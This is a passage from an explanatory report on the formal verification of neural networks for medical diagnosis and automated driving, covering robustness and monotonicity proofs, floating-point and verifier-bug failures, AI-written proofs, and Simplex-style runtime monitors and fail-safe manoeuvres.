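If one altered copy in 1,000 had an error beyond a certain size, about eight of the 8,000 copies should have such an error. The chance that fewer than two would is 0.3 per cent. With 99.7 per cent confidence, the enlarged shape therefore contains the outputs for at least 99.9 per cent of such random changes.

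This statement covers all the pixels together. A separate 99.9 per cent guarantee for each pixel would be almost worthless for a 512 by 512 chest X-ray, because it would allow an average of 262 wrong pixels per image.

| Task | Network | Changes covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures (Baninajjar and colleagues) | 2,048 inputs, 3 hidden layers | Every change of up to 0.01 per input | Up to 24 times as many cases proved after pruning |
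| Irregular heartbeats (Baninajjar and colleagues) | 320 inputs, 2 hidden layers | Every change of up to 0.2 per input | Up to 34 times as many cases proved after pruning |
| Lungs in chest X-rays (Hashemi and colleagues) | 14.8 million parameters | 99.9% of random changes, with 99.7% confidence | 200 images analysed, 5.6 minutes per run |
| Retinal scans (Hashemi and colleagues) | 5.5 million parameters | 99.9% of random changes, with 99.7% confidence | 200 images analysed, 9.8 minutes per run |

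The probabilistic guarantee works for networks far beyond the range of exact methods, but it is weaker than a proof for every input. One random change in 1,000 may still produce an output outside the shape, and an attacker would look for that change. The percentages also apply only to the kind of change that the researchers sampled. In some tests by Hashemi and colleagues, this meant darkening randomly chosen bright pixels, which is very different from the effect of a patient moving during the scan.

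There is less evidence for three-dimensional scans. Tumlin and colleagues tested their method for such data on four-frame videos of handwritten digits and proved 7 of 10 cases robust. Ladner and colleagues' overview of benchmarks from the annual verification competition includes networks for aircraft, power grids, malware and road signs, but none for a medical task.

### Risk scores that never fall as a result gets worse

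Monotonicity is closer to what a clinician would ask for. Take a risk score r for prostate cancer and two patients who differ only in their level of PSA, a protein that tends to rise with the disease. If patient x′ has the higher level, the score should satisfy

r(x′) ≥ r(x).

Unlike local robustness, this property covers every patient within the stated ranges, and a doctor can judge whether it makes sense without knowing how the network works.

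Ordinary training does not ensure that a network's risk score never falls as a laboratory value worsens. For example, the small network r = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1.2) takes a laboratory value x, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and returns a risk r. The risk rises to 0.6 at x = 0.6, then falls to 0.2 at x = 1, so the sickest patients get a low score. In a network with 20 other inputs, such a reversal might affect only patients with an unusual combination of age, stage and treatment, which a test set could easily miss.

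For each combination of on and off neurons, the risk changes at a constant rate as x rises. A verifier has to show that this rate is never negative. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) turns this into an optimisation problem whose solution either proves or rejects the property. During training, the method raises the penalty for violations until the network passes.

Designers can also build monotonicity into the network. If every weight on the path from an input to the output is zero or positive, raising that input can never lower the score. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) squares the weights so that a patient's predicted cumulative risk never falls over time. The same construction would work for a laboratory value.

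*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem arises with real data. The researchers used the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict survival ten years later. A neural network and a model made of decision trees both predicted better survival at some later stages of cancer than at earlier ones, though they disagreed about which stages. The researchers then asked clinicians which inputs should push the prediction in only one direction, and built the answers into the tree model as constraints, which did not reduce its performance.

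They looked for violations in plots of the average prediction, which can hide reversals. If a worse result raises the predicted risk by 5 percentage points for nine patients and lowers it by 10 for the tenth, the average still rises. Formal verification would detect the reversal for the tenth patient.

Monotonicity is the wrong property for potassium, since very low and very high levels are both dangerous. Even a score that gives every patient a risk of 5 per cent satisfies it, just as a network that never gives the drug satisfies the dosing limit. A proof of monotonicity also cannot show that any prediction is right, because the property only restricts how predictions compare.

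### Why nobody can prove that a diagnosis is correct

Written as a formula, a correct diagnostic network would satisfy

*for every patient p, f(x(p)) = d(p),*

where x(p) is the patient's scan and d(p) is the disease that the patient actually has. A verifier can analyse f, but d appears neither in the network nor in the pixels. The property may even be false for every possible network. If two patients have identical scans and only one has cancer, any network that sees only the scan must be wrong about one of them.

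Developers replace d with a label, and every source of labels has weaknesses. A biopsy examines a small sample of tissue and can miss a tumour next to it. Experts who read the same scan may disagree, and a majority vote turns a two-to-one split into a label that looks certain. A proof that a network's outputs match majority-vote labels would show only that the network agrees with the majority.

Follow-up settles some disagreements, but it is slow. Vallon and colleagues needed ten years of follow-up, so they had to use patients diagnosed in 2004 and 2005, whose treatment may differ from today's. They also excluded patients who were alive when last contacted but had been followed for less than ten years, and the remaining group seemed somewhat healthier than the original one. The label records whether a patient died but not the cause of death.

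How likely a result is to be correct also depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. Suppose a network detects 90 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of people without cancer. In a clinic where 10 per cent of patients have cancer, half of its positive results are correct. In a screening programme where 1 per cent of people have cancer, only about 8 per cent of its positive results are correct, even though the network and any proof about it are the same.

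As with simulated pedestrians, researchers could insert artificial tumours into synthetic scans and prove that the network finds them. The proof would apply only to these artificial tumours, and real ones vary in ways that nobody has fully described.

### A stable classifier on a new scanner

MRI scanners often make one part of an image brighter than another. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) puts this variation at 10 to 20 per cent across the image. According to *LapGM* (2022), its strength depends on the shape of the patient's body and the position of the scanner's receiver coils, so a new scanner can change the pattern.

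Suppose a simple classifier reports a lesion when the average brightness of a region exceeds 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the old scanner, healthy tissue has a brightness of 0.50 and lesions 0.70. If each pixel changes by at most 1/255, or about 0.004, the average changes by no more than that. The classifier correctly reports the lesion, and its answer provably stays the same under any such change.

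The hospital then installs a scanner that makes this region 20 per cent darker. The same lesion now has a brightness of 0.56, and the classifier labels it healthy tissue. The new value is 0.04 below the threshold, which is ten times the change the proof allows for, so a verifier would also certify the wrong answer as stable.

A better choice of X would reveal the fault. As in the work on fog, an engineer could describe the darkening with one variable and check whether the network's answer stays the same for every value up to 20 per cent. The verifier would find that the network misses the lesion once the region is more than about 14 per cent darker, and the hospital could learn this before scanning a patient. But a new scanner may also change the noise, sharpness and contrast, and each of these needs its own description. Correction software does not remove the problem either. *LapGM* reports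 that, for strong distortions, leading methods either left some of the distortion or reduced the contrast between tissues.

### Language models

Language models that suggest diagnoses from a patient's description or records are harder to verify than image classifiers. There seems to be no published input set or property for them comparable to those above. Researchers can define a small neighbourhood of an image numerically, but closeness in wording is a poor guide to closeness in meaning. "Chest pain" and "no chest pain" differ by one word and mean the opposite, while two patients may describe the same heart attack in almost entirely different words. The input set X would have to contain every description of the same condition and exclude all others, so defining it would require solving the diagnostic problem.

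The output is just as hard to specify. It may be a list of possible diseases, a question or advice to go to hospital, and whether it is acceptable depends on how urgent the case is. Researchers can test narrower requirements, such as that the advice stays the same when the symptoms are listed in a different order, but a test covers only the cases they try.

Current tools could not check such a property on a large model anyway. Tumlin and colleagues' tool does not yet support attention or models that generate text piece by piece. The sentence classifier in the verification competition has only about 4,000 parameters, while language models commonly have billions.

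A proof can still cover a small program that checks one part of a model's output. If a language model recommended a dose of vancomycin, capping the dose at (L − c)/h would keep the patient's drug level below the toxic limit, under the same assumptions about absorption and clearance. A similar check on the model's diagnosis would require the correct diagnosis as input.

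## How a verified component can fail when it runs

A cap on a drug dose, such as (L − c)/h, is simple enough to prove correct on paper. In a hospital, whether it works also depends on how the computer rounds numbers, whether the program that checked the proof has bugs, whether other software supplies the right concentration c, and whether someone chose the right limit L. Neural networks have the same problems, and their size makes some of these problems worse.

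### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually run neural networks with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The double-precision format keeps 53 binary digits. It can store 2<sup>53</sup> exactly but not 2<sup>53</sup> + 1, which it rounds back to 2<sup>53</sup>. Working from left to right therefore gives

2<sup>53</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>53</sup> = 0.

Subtracting first gives

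2<sup>53</sup> − 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 = 1.

The result of a floating-point sum can depend on the number format as well as the order of operations. The exact value of 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> is 1, but computing it from left to right gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

A neuron may add up thousands of products, and the order of addition can change with the processor, the software library or the number of images in a batch. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore distinguish between theoretical and practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the ideal network, which uses exact numbers. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network could produce on its hardware. Szász and colleagues prove that a theoretically sound verifier need not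 be practically sound.

The sum above shows why. A verifier that does the subtraction first gets 1 as both its lower and upper bound, which is correct in exact arithmetic, but a computer that works from left to right outputs 0. Careful verifiers round their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up, but that does not help here because the verifier's own calculation has no rounding error.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten set-ups, including β-CROWN, a core part of the tool that won the 2025 and 2026 competitions. They built faults into classifiers of handwritten digits, so that each fault appeared only with a certain number format or order of addition. One network classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in one format and 0.11 per cent in the other. None of the ten set-ups reliably detected this fault.

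Another network scored 98.11 per cent when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, and 0.11 per cent when it handled them one at a time. Every verifier detected that fault. No verifier detected the fault in a third network, but that fault did not appear in any of the eight computing environments the researchers tried.

An attacker who knows enough about the computer that will run the network could exploit this weakness. This is a realistic concern for car makers, who buy some components from suppliers as black boxes. The risk is lower for a developer that trains its own network, because rounding errors in ordinary networks are usually small.

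Small rounding errors can still invalidate a proof if the network only just passes. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed this with image classifiers that had no hidden faults. They searched for images on which the network was barely robust according to MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They then found altered images, within the permitted distance, that the running network misclassified. Rounding errors differed between processors and software libraries, so they had to search separately for each implementation.

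One remedy is to require a larger margin. Let u be the largest relative rounding error in a single operation, about 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> in single precision. If a neuron adds n products p₁ to p<sub>n</sub>, a standard result limits its total rounding error to

n · u · (|p₁| + … + |p<sub>n</sub>|),

whatever the order of addition. For 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 100, the limit is 0.006. A verifier could calculate such an allowance for every neuron and require the final margin to exceed the combined effect, instead of merely exceeding zero. For the sum with 2<sup>53</sup>, the allowance would be about 6, so the verifier would return "unknown" instead of a false proof. But the allowances accumulate from layer to layer and may become too large to be useful in a deep network. The formula also does not cover fast convolution methods that rearrange the whole calculation, one of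 which, Jia and Rinard note, has higher numerical error than the others they used.

Fixed-point arithmetic stores each number as a whole number of small steps, such as 1/256, so addition gives the same total in any order, provided that no total exceeds the largest number the format can hold. Multiplication still requires rounding, but the error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a route to practically sound verification, and Jia and Rinard made a similar suggestion in 2020. Rounding the weights to fixed-point values produces a slightly different network, so the developer has to verify that network and not the original.

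A developer can also keep the processor, the software and the order of every operation unchanged, and have the verifier follow exactly the same steps. This is easier for a car maker that chooses the onboard computer than for a company whose diagnostic software runs on each hospital's own machines. Even in the car, an update to a mathematical library could change the order of addition, and the proof would no longer apply.

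### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier may also produce a false proof because of an ordinary programming mistake. Such mistakes are hard to notice, and the organisers of the annual competition can recognise a false proof only if someone finds a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou, the verifier used in the vancomycin study, reported proofs for every query in a benchmark of small transformers. No other tool found a counterexample, and Marabou's results were found to be unsound only later.

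*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on cases with known answers. It consists of 26 small trained networks, with 10 to 75 inputs each, and 206 planted counterexamples that the usual search methods did not find. A verifier that "proves" a property for one of these cases must contain a bug.

Three established tools failed:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave false proofs for all 10 planted cases in two of the networks when they split neurons into cases.
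- The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of 30 planted cases in three other networks, two of them small transformers.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither could process the transformers. None of the tools failed on the plain ReLU networks that make up most of the benchmark.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both used a library called auto_LiRPA to calculate bounds for average pooling, an operation that slides a small window across an image and averages the values inside it. The library assumed that the window always moved by its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the library calculated wrong bounds without any warning. Anyone who had compared the two tools would have seen them agree. The library's developers have since fixed the bug, but the cause of Marabou's failures remains unknown. Its developers suspect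 the connection to an outside optimisation program.

A proof certificate lets people check a result without trusting the verifier. It records the steps of the proof in enough detail for a much simpler program to repeat them. Take the earlier network that calculates the distance between x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the property that the output never exceeds 1.5. In the case where x₁ ≥ x₂, a counterexample would need

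x₁ − x₂ > 1.5, with x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0.

Combining these inequalities gives 1 > 1.5, which is impossible. A certificate can list which inequalities to combine in each case. The checker only has to do the additions and confirm that the cases cover every input.

In the vancomycin proof, the proof assistant accepts Marabou's result without rechecking it. A certificate would close this gap, but a proof with a million cases would need a very long one. Zhou and colleagues note that existing certificate methods work only with a specific verifier, so they cannot check results from most other tools. A certificate also does not solve the rounding problem if it describes the network in exact arithmetic.

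Another remedy is to verify the checking program itself. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) does this for a program that checks each of a network's answers. The program first calculates L, an upper limit on how fast the gap between two scores can change as the input changes. An input change of size ε can alter the gap by at most εL, so if the highest score leads every other by more than εL, no change of that size can alter the answer. With L = 3 and ε = 0.5, for example, the lead must be more than 1.5.

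The method is simple, but Tobler and colleagues found three faults in an earlier program that used it. One made the program certify any answer in which all the scores were equal, although a tie is the easiest result to change. Another made it miscalculate L when some weights were very small. When the researchers rescaled the weights of an ordinary digit classifier in a way that should have made no difference, the program reported that 98.42 per cent of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust. But for 8,682 of the images it had certified, they found a permitted change that altered the answer. The third fault came from floating-point rounding.

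Tobler and colleagues' own version handles fully connected ReLU networks and uses exact fractions. They proved its code correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, but acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain. Their proof treats the network's scores as exact, although the network normally rounds them.

### Where proved code meets unproved code

A verified component needs other software to supply its inputs and carry out its decisions. The best evidence about this connection comes from conventional software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers so that the service continues if one fails. The developers had proved that their programs correctly followed a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies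 consistent. In more than eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a message arrived in pieces |
| Tools around the verifier | 3 | A build tool reported that incorrect programs had passed |
| Specification | 2 | The written property allowed a server to carry out a repeated request twice |
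| Proved protocols | 0 | None found |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. One system deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. In another case, the proof did not cover memory use, and a function generated from the proved code ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

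The build tool failed when the prover, the program that searches for proofs, crashed at startup because it came with incompatible libraries. The build tool had code to detect such a crash, but that code never ran because the tool stopped reading the output after an earlier line that reported no errors. The tool then accepted any program, even one that asserted something false. A similar bug made Dafny itself report that files had passed if the user interrupted the check. The developers have fixed both bugs.

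These results support formal verification, because protocols are hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues also read a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They attribute the difference to redundancy. A single programming mistake is enough to make unproved code fail, but proved code can violate its specification only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides the first. The comparison is rough because the unverified systems were larger and had far more users, and the study covered only three verified systems.

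By the same argument, verification stops helping at the connecting code, which has no second layer of protection. One mistake there can make a verified component fail even though its proof is correct. An earlier study cited by Fonseca and colleagues found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, and 11 of them were in CompCert, the verified compiler.

A mistake in units could make a verified car controller fail. Suppose the stop-sign controller runs in a car that is travelling at 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to stop. The sign is 30 metres away, so the car should already be braking. If the perception software reports the distance in feet, the controller receives the number 98, treats it as metres, and may accelerate, even though every step of its proof is correct.

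Timing can fail in the same way. If a busy computer delays the braking command by 0.3 seconds, the safe following distance in the earlier highway example rises from 79 to 93 metres. A proof about the network cannot rule out this delay, because the delay depends on what else the computer is doing.

Testing is well suited to finding bugs in these connections. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests that sent repeated and reordered messages, interrupted disk writes and simulated errors from the operating system. The tests focused on the connecting code, the specification and the verification tools, and detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Engineers could test a car's software similarly by feeding it late camera frames, missing values and distances in the wrong units.

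### Mistakes in the specification

A server that carries out the same request twice can do damage, for example by repeating a bank transfer. One of the three systems contained code to prevent this, but its written specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the protection, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include this protection. They added a comment to the code to explain this. A user who relied on the words "formally verified" could easily have assumed that the protection had been verified too.

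The other mistake was in a test program that was supposed to check that a photo existed before a user saw the message announcing it. Instead it checked for the message, which it had already found, so the check could never fail.

Deliberately breaking a program is a good way to find gaps in its specification. If the broken version still passes verification, the specification is missing a requirement. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that randomly changed three functions. It needed an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts to find a version that passed without the protection against repeated requests.

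The same test would work for neural networks, but only for faults that someone thinks of trying. An engineer could swap in the dosing network that always answers "zero", see it pass, add a requirement such as a minimum drug concentration, and check that the network now fails.

### Proofs written by AI

Proving conventional code correct used to take years of expert work, so few projects attempted it. Language models now do much of that work. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that proof writing suits them particularly well because a small, trusted checker rejects any invalid proof, so the model can keep trying until it finds a valid one. No such checker would reject a wrong diagnosis from the same model.

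Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its Claude model proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal-methods company, on the project. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

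The proofs cover compiled code, the machine instructions that a processor runs, so users do not have to trust the compiler. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show only that test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply only to 239 starting points in the libraries and to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

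A car computer with a different type of processor runs different machine instructions, so it would need a new proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for x86, a processor design much more widely used than RISC-V. The proof covers the behaviour of a complete Linux program from start to finish. Leip's team combined AI models with expert guidance and aims to make the method reusable for other programs.

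Much of the software around a driving or diagnostic network is conventional code of this kind. It decodes camera images, reads scan files, passes messages between components and enforces limits on commands. Proofs that this code cannot crash would remove a source of failure. But a program could decode every chest scan without crashing and still swap left and right. To rule that out, someone would have to specify the decoder's correct output, which is much easier than specifying a correct diagnosis.

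AI-written programs also show the pattern that Fonseca and colleagues found. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved in the language Lean. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results of 105 million test runs, which found no memory errors in the program's own code but revealed two bugs in parts that the proofs did not cover.

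*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) warns that people often read too much into such proofs. A checker can confirm each step, but people still have to judge the definitions, the models of the processor and operating system, and the checker itself. Keles recommends saying that particular properties of a program have been verified, rather than calling the program "formally verified". He also expects review to become harder, because AI produces proofs much faster than experts can examine what the proofs establish. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, likewise argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the main difficulty has moved from writing proofs to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

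For cars and medical devices, those choices depend on facts outside the code. Even the highway proof and its simulator used different models of how cars move between time steps, and a real road is harder to model than a simulator. A developer could prove every line of a car's conventional code correct and still need road data to estimate how often its neural network fails to detect a pedestrian.

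## Runtime monitors and fallback manoeuvres in automated cars

If developers cannot prove in advance that a driving network is safe, they can use a runtime monitor to check its decisions during the drive. When a check fails, the monitor triggers a fallback, which may be a simpler controller, an emergency manoeuvre or a person. The proof only has to cover the monitor and the fallback, so the network can be any size.

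### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call the standard design of this kind Simplex. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical machines and update control software while the machine was running. It has three parts:

- A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, drives most of the time. Nobody has proved it safe.
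- A safe controller does something much simpler, such as braking in the lane, and engineers can prove what it achieves.
- A monitor decides which of the two controls the car.

The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent a collision. Let R be the set of states from which the safe controller provably avoids one. If the monitor leaves the high-performance controller in charge, it cannot intervene until its next check. It therefore leaves that controller in charge only if every state the car could reach before the next check is in R. Otherwise, it switches to the safe controller at once.

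For a stationary lorry at distance d, this condition is the stop-sign rule of Fulton and colleagues in another form. With speed v, braking rate b, maximum acceleration a and T seconds between checks, the high-performance controller may continue only if

d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/2b.

At 20 metres per second, with b = 5, a = 2 and T = 0.5, the car could cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second before the next check. It would then need 44.1 metres to stop, so the monitor has to switch when the lorry is less than 54.4 metres away.

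A monitor that compared the lorry's distance only with the car's current stopping distance of 40 metres would switch too late. With the lorry 45 metres away, it would keep the high-performance controller running. Half a second later the lorry could be 34.75 metres away, and the car would hit it at 35 kilometres per hour even under full braking.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes the switching logic as the key challenge in designing such a system. In its version for automated vehicles, the monitor calculates the car's reachable set during the drive and switches to the fallback when that set touches an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set.

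A proof based on cautious assumptions restricts the network more. If engineers could guarantee braking of only 3 metres per second squared, the monitor in the example would have to switch at 83.8 metres, even when the brakes could deliver 5. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) address this problem for mobile robots. They use several safe controllers and work out during operation which states each one can handle in the current conditions. Their system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

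The monitor can also return control to the network, as in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), where it does so once the system is safe and stable again. If the monitor returned control as soon as the switching condition held, the two controllers might alternate several times a second, so it makes sense to require some extra distance first.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a car with a main controller and two fallback controllers, both based on the RSS distance rules. The first fallback avoids collisions while still pursuing a goal, such as reaching a stopping place. If the conditions it needs are about to fail, the second takes over and only avoids collisions. Each switch happens slightly early, so that the next controller starts from a state it can handle.

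Engineers disagree about how much of a Simplex system they must prove in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that puts most of the effort into verifying the backup controller, the monitor and the switch. This suits simple fallbacks such as Auto GCAS, which uses a fixed roll and pull-up to stop aircraft from flying into the ground. The other school assumes nothing about the backup controller and checks its planned path during operation. If the path fails the check, the system returns to the last path that passed.

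*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach and proves that it is safe. Even the backup can then be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented every collision.

### Turning a proof into a check during the drive

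Prebet and colleagues used ModelPlex to verify networks before a drive, but it can also turn a control envelope into a runtime monitor. For their simplified car, the envelope allows a velocity v at position p only if p + Tv > 0, where T is the longest time between decisions.

ModelPlex works out which changes the envelope permits between the moment before a decision and the moment after it. With a plus sign for values after the decision and t for the time since the last one, the check is

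p<sup>+</sup> = p, and p<sup>+</sup> + Tv<sup>+</sup> > 0, and t<sup>+</sup> = 0.

The first condition requires the controller to leave the recorded position unchanged, since only motion can change it. The second is the safety condition, and the third requires the controller to restart the clock. If p is 10 metres and T is 2 seconds, a velocity of −4 metres per second passes because 10 − 8 is positive, while −6 metres per second fails because 10 − 12 is negative. The monitor needs only these numbers, so it works without access to the controller's internals.

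The formula for the highway car is longer but works in the same way. Suppose that two cars travel at 20 metres per second and the rear one has a neural controller that decides every half second. The rear car can brake at 4 metres per second squared and the front car at 8, so they need 50 and 25 metres to stop. The required gap depends on the action:

| Action of the rear car | Gap needed | Allowed at 38 m? |
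|---|---|---|
| Brake | 25 m | Yes |
| Hold speed | 35 m | Yes |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 40.4 m | No |

A network normally gives each action a probability, such as 60 per cent to accelerating, 30 per cent to holding speed and 10 per cent to braking. If accelerating is unsafe, a monitor that overrides the network would reject it and brake instead. A shield would remove accelerating from the list and choose the most probable remaining action, so the car would hold its speed. Developers can also use a shield during training.

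Prebet and colleagues also tried a shield on their first highway network. Like the override, it prevented every crash when the car ahead braked hard. Either method raised the network's average reward, the simulator's score for driving performance, from 5.44 to 16.47. In ordinary traffic, where the network alone had scored 17.63, the shielded version matched the best result without crashing, so by this measure the shield caused no visible loss of driving performance.

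The shield and the override scored equally in the hard-braking test but led to different driving. The shielded car held its speed in 6.3 per cent of time steps, while the overridden car never did. Shielding may matter more on a real road, where needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, but the simulations did not measure that. Shielding also needs a short list of actions to choose from, which a network that outputs a continuous steering angle does not provide.

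The override method, VeriPhy, can generate machine code with provably correct arithmetic, which would remove the rounding errors that undermine some network proofs. These tests used an ordinary Python version without that guarantee.

### Keeping a safe stop available

Braking in the lane is not always the best way out. If a car cuts in at short range, swerving onto an empty shoulder may work when braking would not. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, therefore have the car plan a fresh fallback several times a second. It may start a new manoeuvre only after verifying a safe way to end it:

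1. An ordinary planner, which may be a neural network, proposes a path based on what other road users will probably do.
2. A second program calculates every place that those road users could legally occupy over the next few seconds.
3. The software finds the last moment at which the car could leave the proposed path and still avoid all those places.
4. From that point it plans an emergency path, called a fail-safe trajectory. The path must end in a state that can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
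5. If this succeeds, the car may follow the new plan. If it fails, the car continues with the previous plan, including the emergency path at its end.

The proof works like the invariant proofs for cruise control. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. In each later round it either adopts a new plan that ends safely or keeps an old plan that ends safely, so it always has a safe plan.

The software accepts emergency paths that leave enough room either to brake or to swerve. Under the limits used in Pek and Althoff's tests, a car at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 28 metres to react and stop in front of a stationary obstacle. Moving 3.5 metres sideways takes about 1.2 seconds, in which the car travels 17 metres. If the next lane is free, the car can therefore travel another 11 metres before it has to act.

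Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the resulting property legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. A driver who runs a red light may still hit the car. Pek and Althoff argue that a collision would therefore prove that someone else had broken the rules. This holds only if the car's sensors, brakes and software worked as the proof assumes.

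A BMW 7 Series made 127 test drives and stayed safe in all of them. One experiment used a deliberately bad planner that picked random speeds, weaved from side to side and ignored obstacles. The planner accelerated the car towards a foam dummy vehicle, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped the car directly in front of the dummy. In other drives, the car swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated vehicle that cut in and braked, and into the next lane to avoid a foam pedestrian. The test scenes were simple and included no real traffic.

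To find out how often the system would intervene in real traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives on a 17-kilometre route near Munich with a person at the wheel. They then ran the software on the recordings, treating the driver's actions as the proposed plan. In the drive with the most interventions, the software made 6,157 checks, found a safe emergency path in 98.4 per cent of them, and would have intervened in the other 101.

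They examined each of these cases by hand and judged 47 interventions justified. In more than half of those, the driver was too close to the car ahead. The other 54 were false alarms. Most occurred because the software lacked the right-of-way rules and predicted that an oncoming car would turn across the driver's path. Others came from numerical failures in the optimisation program. The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30 per cent.

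The system raised false alarms in less than 1 per cent of checks, but the drives lasted only about 23 minutes on average. The recordings also cannot show how many crashes the system would prevent, because the software never took control from the human driver.

A more comfortable emergency stop can lead to more interventions. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that gentle braking takes longer, so the software has to predict other road users' movements further into the future. The areas they might occupy grow, so more proposed paths fail the check.

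The method works regardless of what produces the proposed plan. *SanDRA* (2025) applies it to a large language model that chooses driving manoeuvres. On a motorway, the emergency path may end with a switch to a cruise controller already proved safe, so the car doesn't have to stop.

### Driving on after a breakdown

A car can follow an emergency path only if it can still brake and steer. Automated cars therefore need duplicate braking and steering parts, a second computer to run the fallback, and a second power supply. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, gives the example of a car that loses its main power supply and stops safely on backup power.

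Duplication helps most when the parts fail independently. Suppose each of two braking units fails once in 10,000 hours and the car needs a minute to stop after the first failure. If the failures are independent, both units fail within the same minute about once in three billion hours. If 1 per cent of failures disable both units, for example through a shared cable, the car loses its brakes about once in a million hours.

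If a car has two computers and their outputs differ, it cannot determine which is wrong, so some designs use three and follow the majority. This protects against a broken chip, but if all three computers run the same network on the same images, they will all fail to detect the same pedestrian.

The response to a failure depends on the level of automation. At level 3, the system drives but may ask a person to take over, and SAE International expects it to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. At level 4, the system must bring the car to a safe stop by itself, though it may do so at reduced speed or with limited steering. If the driving system fails completely, a separate function in the vehicle can bring the car to a controlled stop in its path.

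### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A dead camera is easier to detect than an image unlike any the network was trained on. A monitor can score each image by how much it differs from the training images and trigger the fallback when the score passes a threshold. The threshold is hard to set. At ten images a second, a detector with one false alarm in 10,000 images would interrupt the trip about every 17 minutes. Waiting for ten alarms in a row would prevent most of these interruptions, but a car at 20 metres per second would travel 20 metres in the meantime.

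A more unusual image is also not necessarily more dangerous. One of Ghalan and colleagues' steering networks performed worst in moderate fog, which a detector set to react only to dense fog would have missed.

ModelPlex can produce a different kind of detector, which checks whether the surroundings move as the proof assumes. For example, it would detect a lead car braking harder than the assumed maximum. Prebet and colleagues used a shield that normally restricts the network only while this check passes, because the proof does not cover other situations.

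In their tests, the simulator differed from the model so often that this rule would have switched off the shield in most situations. They replaced it with a simpler check of whether the car could still avoid a collision by braking, but they still had to widen the permitted range of speeds because the simulator occasionally produced values outside it. Such a detector can show that a proof no longer applies, but someone still has to decide what the car should do next.

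### Remote assistance

A car that cannot interpret a scene can ask a remote human assistant, who looks at the images and confirms or suggests a course of action. The car still does the driving, so a connection delay does not immediately endanger anyone, but the car may have to wait in the road for an answer.

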